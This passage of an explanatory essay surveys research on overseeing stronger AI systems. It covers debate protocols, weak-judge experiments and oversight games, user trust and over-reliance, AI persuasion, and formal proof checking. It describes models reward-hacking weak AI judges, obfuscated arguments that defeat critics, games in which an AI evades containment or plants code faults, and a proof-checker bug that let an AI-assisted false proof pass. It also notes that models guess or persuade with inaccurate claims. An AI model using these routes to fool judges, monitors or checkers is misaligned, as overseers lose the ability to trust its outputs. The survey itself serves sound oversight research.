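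The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues don't assume this is always true, and say researchers have to test it experimentally for each kind of question and judge.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a model claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge doesn't want to count them, so the model also has to state how many are below 500. If it gives the true figure, 95, its total requires 75 primes in the upper half, which is two too many. The second model disputes the count for the upper half, the first has to split that range too, and the disputed range halves each time. After about ten halvings only one number is left, such as 851, which the first model has counted as prime. The judge only has to check some additions and confirm that 851 is 23 × 37. Nobody could list all the primes below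 a number with a hundred digits, but about 330 halvings would still lead to a single number.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program *H* whose running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. Alone, *H* can answer only questions that it has time to work out. If a single model supplies a solution for *H* to check, *H* can also settle problems like sudoku. In a debate about question *q*, the first model can win if

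$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

This means that the model has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever its opponent replies, it has a good next statement, and so on until *H* accepts. With enough turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

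The theorem assumes that both models always find the best possible statement, no matter how much computing that takes, and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. In the example about prime numbers, the second model has to know which half contains the false count. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach this limit. They also worry that people may keep a false belief no matter what anyone says against it.

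The only formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. But neither player could lie about a pixel, so the judge received only true information.

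### When neither side can find the flaw

Suppose a huge number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a practical amount of time. A dishonest model claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Its opponent knows that one of the ten claims about the ranges is false, but not which one. If the opponent has to choose one to attack, it will probably choose a true one and lose.

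Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They note that such arguments had already appeared unplanned in experiments by 2020.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered a partial answer, a form of debate in which the honest side has the advantage even with limited computing time. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument, not just the disputed part, in a form that a person could check.

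In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and labels it too high or too low. If the label is correct, the prover earns a reward proportional to the estimate's error.

In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, and the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that claim's range into ten again, the next estimate will be off by about 1 point. The estimator can also say that the number is almost certainly not prime, and the prover can't gain by disputing that.

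However, an honest prover can also lose, because the estimator can give low probabilities to the parts of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some small number *ρ*. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most do has a *ρ* of 4. A conclusion that fails if any one of *q* claims fails has a *ρ* of *q*.

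The protocol guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. If *ρ* is 4 and the argument has five levels, this is 1/4,096. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than this reward, and the bound on its computing grows with the square of the precision it needs, so each extra level multiplies the bound by at least 16. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than long proofs in which every step has to hold.

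Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a false argument even if the argument is unstable. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined the work found and fixed the error.

### Evidence the judge could not see

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had strong language models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Without help, weaker models acting as judges scored near chance. Debate helped both model and human judges, and it helped more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. It also worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In most consultancy experiments, the researchers assign that model the wrong answer half the time.

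Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate still tended to beat a single adviser, but by less. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat the judge's unaided answer. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

Together, the two studies suggest that much of the early success came from debaters quoting evidence. A judge who can't read a text learns something from any accurate quotation of it, even if the judge is cleverer than both debaters. Such a judge lacks information, but anyone overseeing a more capable system will also have less ability than the system.

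### Five pairs of models on code and logic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate when the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with a single adviser, the proposer defending its own solution. This comparison is fairer than the earlier ones because nobody assigned the adviser a false answer to defend.

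The tasks were 976 programming problems, which hidden tests could mark, and 120 visual logic puzzles with exact answers. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

where *a* is the number of solutions that rightly got the verdict, *b* the number that wrongly got it and *c* the number that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 70 percent of solutions are right and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70 percent but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because it never catches a wrong one.

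The last column shows how much macro-F1 rose when the judge heard a debate instead of a single adviser, in hundredths:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
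| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges and had no detectable effect on the other two. The first judge's gain fell to 7.3 with simpler instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

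Debate worked where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. For the last two pairs, the critic had practically no advantage at this. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the results, since the first pair has the smallest gap in the table and a large gain, while the last pair has a wider gap and no gain.

Those two judges also did less of their own checking after a debate. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 percent of cases after hearing a single adviser, but in only 31 percent after a debate, when it tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. The three judges that benefited from debate still checked in at least 91 percent of cases.

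The debate itself added little. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first opinion did as well as those who read the whole exchange, and on the successful pairs they scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer could have got almost the same labels from the critic alone, at least if the critic was honest.

Elasky and colleagues then replaced the first judge with a model as strong as the debaters. The score with a single adviser rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the score with debate stayed at about 0.83. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the stronger judge could find more of the mistakes unaided. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and both logic pairs were successes, so the type of task may also have affected the results.

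### Rewarding the models for winning

Elasky and colleagues didn't train their models to win, so they couldn't test what happens once a model learns what persuades its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems, and the model was soon solving more. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the model's reward was the share in its favour. In the debate version, a critic received the remaining share.

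Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its reward kept rising because the judge approved more and more wrong solutions. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near there, and the judge remained accurate for much longer. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that and training without a critic. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because on a task without known answers nobody could see accuracy peak and know when to stop training.

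A weaker judge benefited more from a longer debate. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It became unreliable sooner than the normal judge, but letting the model reply to the critic raised its accuracy to nearly what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra reply, just as the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from rebuttals.

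The results are less encouraging for the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. In early trials with no length limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, and they think that without such restrictions, training by debate will usually teach models to exploit the judge. It is also evidently easier to know that a solution is wrong than to convince a weaker judge of it. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved slowly, while one trained to give its own verdict learned to do so accurately.

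### Trials with people

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, half with mainstream views of the disease and half with sceptical ones. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with access to sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 sessions with a single adviser.

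The single adviser was wrong about half the time by design, and the human judges often followed it anyway. Based on the reported results, judges were right in 84 percent of sessions when the adviser was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. If these rates stayed the same, judges would be as accurate with an adviser that was right 70 percent of the time as they were with debate. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

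Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, but only modestly. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser. Always answering "50 percent" would score 0.25.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with 507 people in five conditions. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among judges who read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among those who questioned a single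 adviser.

The debate group happened to start below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be a return towards 50. With about 100 people per condition, chance could also explain the final 9-point difference between the groups. But another group, which read debates before discussing them, rose from 52 to 63 percent. Although that increase wasn't statistically significant by itself, it makes a real benefit from debate more likely. Discussing the debates afterwards didn't improve accuracy further.

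The AI judges gave mixed results, so the paper's title is too sweeping. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Most of the larger models already knew many of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. The human judges don't quite fit this pattern, since they probably faced the largest gap and still improved.

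### How success depends on the size of the gap

Engels and colleagues measured the effect of the capability gap more directly by having 14 language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. In one game, the overseer judged a debate. In the others, it had to identify the hidden culprit in the party game Mafia, spot a fault planted in a program, or keep an AI system contained in a role-play. The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then compared these with a general rating based on which chatbot answers people preferred.

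They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability *g* as follows:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play, and small improvements make no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its skill rises at a steady rate *α*. Above $g_2$, its skill has reached the game's ceiling. All three parts appeared in a simple test where players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins.

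The same gap can therefore matter a lot or not at all, depending on where the two sides are on their curves. In debate, judges got better as their general ability rose, but debaters hardly did, which is good for oversight. With planted faults, opponents improved more than overseers for the same rise in general ability, so the overseers' position worsens as both sides improve.

Engels and colleagues estimate that when the opponent is 400 points above the overseer in general rating, oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent with planted faults and 9.4 percent in the containment game. A debate judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so a judge who succeeds 51.7 percent of the time contributes almost nothing useful. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless cite debate as the most successful of the four.

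### Chains of overseers

These percentages already assume that developers use the best possible chain of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the system people want to control. This makes the gap in strength smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose that a point of general rating is worth a point in the game for both sides. Let *D* be the total gap and *L* the overseer's lead, meaning how many points it would be ahead of an opponent of equal general ability. A chain with *n* equal links then succeeds with probability

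$$\left(1+10^{(D/n-L)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

| Links | No lead | Lead of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 88% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 85% |

Extra links help when the game favours the overseer, because each link then becomes fairly safe, although too many hurt slightly as the small risks add up. When the game favours neither side, even a tiny step is about as likely to fail as to succeed, so more steps only add more chances to fail. Developers would therefore gain more from finding tasks that favour the overseer than from adding links on tasks that don't.

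The calculation treats a model as a trustworthy overseer once a weaker one has beaten it in a single game. Winning a debate or spotting a planted fault doesn't establish that a real system is trustworthy. The estimates for a 400-point gap also go beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines to cover the rest and assumed that neither side reaches a plateau.

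## Users judging how much a model knows

Most people who consult a language model decide whether to act on its answer without the second, opposing model that judges in debate experiments have. The decision is hardest when they already had a different answer in mind.

### When to follow the model

Suppose a person gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and a model gets 90 percent right, with independent errors. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. Only the person is right on 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent, of questions, and only the model is right on 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 percent. They therefore disagree on 34 percent of questions, and the model is right in 79 percent of those. If the person's accuracy is *h* and the model's is *m*, the model is right in this share of disagreements:

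$$\frac{m(1-h)}{m(1-h)+h(1-m)}$$

In another subject, the same model may be right only 60 percent of the time. The user and the model then disagree on 46 percent of questions, and the model is right in only 39 percent of those. A user who always follows the model improves from 70 to 90 percent in the first subject but drops to 60 percent in the second. Deferring too much, as in the second subject, is called *over-reliance*, and deferring too little is called *under-reliance*.

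The exact shares depend on the errors being independent, but the person can choose whom to follow without assuming this. However much the errors overlap, the share of questions that only the model gets right exceeds the share that only the person gets right by exactly *m* − *h*. The person needs to know whether *m* is larger than *h* in the subject at hand.

If half the questions come from each subject, always following the model gives 75 percent accuracy, never following it gives 70 percent, and following it only in its strong subject gives 80 percent. A user who guesses the subject by coin toss gets 72.5 percent, which is worse than always following the model. To do better than always following it, a user has to identify the subject correctly more than two thirds of the time.

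People also have to doubt a model more selectively as it improves. Suppose that when a person and the model disagree, the person rejects 60 percent of the model's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. Over 1,000 questions in the weak subject, they would correctly overrule the model 168 times and wrongly overrule it 18 times. If the model were right 99 percent of the time, a person who rejected answers at the same rates would correctly overrule it about 4 times and wrongly overrule it about 30 times.

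### What people learn from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

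The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its answer and which users don't normally see. To measure discrimination, they took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one received the higher confidence. Guessing at random would score 50 percent. The models' own confidence scored 75 percent for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 78 percent for GPT-4o, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored only 59 or 60 percent. The explanations conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers to doubt.

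People also overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overestimation. The researchers wanted a full range of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right. People who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have guessed too high. That doesn't explain the poor discrimination, though, because someone whose estimates are all too high can still rate the correct answers higher than the wrong ones.

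In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only the answer and how sure the model was. People believed answers with long explanations most and answers with no reasons least, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent at this with long explanations and 57 percent with no reasons. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that developers have unintentionally encouraged long explanations, since training on human approval can raise approval more than accuracy.

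In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. They would have done slightly better by always following the model, even though they overestimated it. People who said they knew more about a subject weren't noticeably better at judging the model's answers in it.

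### Guessing what else a model can do

A user who has seen a model answer one question well still has to decide which other questions to give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use two imaginary models to show how this can go wrong. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it do multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects. If the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

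The researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, the revised estimates were sometimes badly wrong. People who saw Llama 2, a 2023 model, answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could tell which of two short stories described a clear wrong, but it could not. Llama 2 also tracked players changing positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording.

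The paper's best-known finding is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people trust them with the wrong questions. Let *b* be a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers scored each belief as

$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. Someone with this *α* should use the model only if *b* is above *α*/(1 + *α*). When *α* is 1, the threshold is 50 percent, and GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569 out of 1. At a threshold of 99 percent, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

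A difference of 0.013 is too small to support a strong conclusion, especially since the researchers tested only 500 pairs of questions and used a small language model's predictions in place of people's actual beliefs. They also divided each model's score by the highest it could have received, which removes GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on what people expected on questions the model got wrong. People gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. It is safer to conclude that people were about equally bad at anticipating both models' mistakes.

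Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change as they got used to language models. The models have also changed, but success in one area is still an unreliable guide to success in another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do at work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability. Anyone who relied on the index alone could easily have expected too much of these models, though Hong didn't measure users' expectations.

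### Developers judging their own speed

Programmers can misjudge whether AI speeds up their work, even though they can see whether code runs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

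The developers recorded the time they spent on each task, but nobody could see how long the same task would have taken the other way. The tasks averaged two hours and varied a great deal. A 19 percent delay on a two-hour task is about 23 minutes, which is easy to blame on the task. The effect shows up only in an average over many randomly assigned tasks.

The developers were free not to use AI even when it was available. If they could have told in advance which tasks it would speed up, they could have used it only on those and lost no time. The slowdown is therefore a sign that they relied on AI too much, unless they accepted the delay because AI made the work easier or more pleasant.

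The result applies to experienced developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Developers who refuse to give up AI may have judged its value correctly, but METR can't check this from the experiment, because it has no times for the tasks they held back.

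In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. By the median answers, AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR worded the question. Part of the difference may come from low-value tasks that AI speeds up, such as making an extra dashboard for a researcher's data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated.

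A more recent pilot measured workers' results rather than relying on their impressions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps. But everyone's success was measured by the program's running time, and the fixed task prevented people from choosing work that suited their tool.

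### Persuasive and correct

An answer can also convince people without being right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations of about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare. Their conversation partners rated their own agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

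AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

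Policy questions have no answer key, so changing one's mind about them isn't a mistake in itself. But listeners also rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the researchers could check those ratings against the accuracy of the partner's claims. The correlation between the rating and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, even though the AI systems differed widely in accuracy. Inaccuracy therefore accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in suspicion. Listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Nobody in the conversation was assigned to dispute the claims, as an opponent in a debate would.

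Among the people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less to someone who acts on an answer the same day.

### When a model answers without knowing

Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when they don't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests this with 6,000 factual questions in six fields. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The firm also reports wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which amounts to how often it guesses when it doesn't know.

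Suppose that two models each know the answer to a share *a* of questions, and that a model guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest. When it gives an answer, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)g}$$

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 percent of questions, but one guesses wrongly on 5 percent of the remaining questions and the other on 60 percent. When they answer, the first is right 97 percent of the time and the second 71 percent. A user who has learned to trust the first model's answers would trust the second's far too much, even though both models know the same amount.

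A low rate isn't a sign of knowledge either. In results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 percent, and a net score of 43. It must have answered about 24 percent of the questions wrongly and declined about 9 percent, so it guessed on nearly three quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A user who wants as many right answers as possible may prefer a model like Fable 5.1 if they can check the answers, but may otherwise do better with a model that knows less and declines more.

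The scoring rule favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Vafa and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold for someone who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right one is good. A person asking about a drug dose would want a much higher threshold, so a model that follows this rule may still guess too often for them.

Even someone who follows these scores can misread a change in them. When Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most scores fell, although the models had not become worse.

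### Helping users doubt the right answers

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether a model's wording could help users judge its accuracy. Their second experiment included explanations in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. This wording was unrelated to the model's real confidence, so the researchers kept only the cases where the two happened to match, to simulate an assistant whose wording always matches its confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the true accuracy of all three models, and people were better at telling each model's right answers from its wrong ones.

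The improvement depends on the model's confidence being informative. The researchers tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, where a model can give one probability for its answer. A long report may contain fifty claims that deserve different amounts of trust, and a single "somewhat sure" at the top wouldn't tell the reader which ones to check.

Judging the models better didn't lead to better answers, however, because people knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they had reason to doubt. This result is expected. If a model is right 40 percent of the time on questions where its confidence is low, and the user would be right 35 percent of the time, the user should still follow the model's answer. A "not sure" from the model becomes useful when the user can look the answer up, ask somebody else or put off the decision, but the experiment allowed none of these.

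People with more expertise do go back to some answers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. That is a sensible use of attention if models make more mistakes on such requests. But the figures don't show whether the scientists picked out the wrong answers, and the messages would not reveal checks made in the laboratory.

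Users can also track how often a model is right if they eventually learn the correct answers. Suppose a person records who was right in the first nine disagreements in each of the two subjects from the start of this section, then follows the model only in subjects where it was right at least five times. They would have a 98 percent chance of choosing correctly whether to follow the model in its strong subject, and a 75 percent chance in its weak one. Their accuracy would average 78.5 percent, compared with 75 percent for always following the model and 80 percent for someone who knew from the beginning where it was strong. They would have to start a new tally whenever the developer replaced the model.

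## Experts judging AI-written proofs and research ideas

Users can learn when to trust a model by recording when it is right, but only if they eventually learn the right answers. A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid even when no person understands it. Only other researchers can judge a new research idea at the time it is proposed. AI systems now rival specialists at both writing proofs and proposing research ideas, and the specialists can judge the proofs much better than the ideas.

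### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. To check a proof, a computer needs every step in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used system for this, a human or AI author writes a script of high-level instructions. Lean runs the script and builds a *proof object*, which spells out every logical step. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that the proof object proves the statement (Lean, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

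One example is the claim that the square of every even number is even. An even number is 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The proof object is a recipe that takes *k* and returns 2*k*², along with the algebra that turns (2*k*)² into 2(2*k*²). The kernel checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem, regardless of how anyone thought of 2*k*².

A harder theorem needs more steps, but each step follows the same few rules, so a small program can check a proof of any difficulty. Finding a proof is the hard part, as with a sudoku, but checking one can still take a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more, is 13 million lines long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that the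 writer ran out of memory trying to process the proof and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

A mathematician who distrusts an AI system can therefore still accept its proof. The script may be bizarre or even deceptive, but it has to produce a proof object that passes the proof checker.

### When the checker is wrong

That argument assumes that the kernel has no bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows.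 The developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported.

Cautious users run a second checker written by other people. Kumar's file also passed one of these, Nanoda, because the copy used was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura, by contrast, sees value in a second checker because a false proof now has to exploit two different bugs.

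Two checkers protect well against accidents. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their bugs were unrelated, the chance that both would accept it would be 1 in a million. But that calculation doesn't apply if a model searches for a proof that both will accept. Kumar can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the Nanoda bug. Checkers can also share bugs, as language-model judges share errors. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design.

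Lean's developers responded with a checker that had been proved correct. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude, under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner, wrote the new checker, con-leche, and proved that it can't accept a contradiction. The old checker verified that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, and it assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A second version of con-leche, in another programming language, guards against faults in the software that runs the first.

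*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used the new checker in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

A checker compares a proof with a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement matches what they meant. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as a meaningful statement. This version is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

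That mistake does little harm, because nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, "If there is a largest prime number, then the Riemann hypothesis is true" can be proved in a few lines because there is no largest prime, but the proof doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. A 2026 lecture in Hanoi for VIASM, a mathematics institute, advises students to ask whether a theorem's conditions can be met.

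An expert can read two lines quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the still unproved Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's writer has met nobody who claims to have checked them all.

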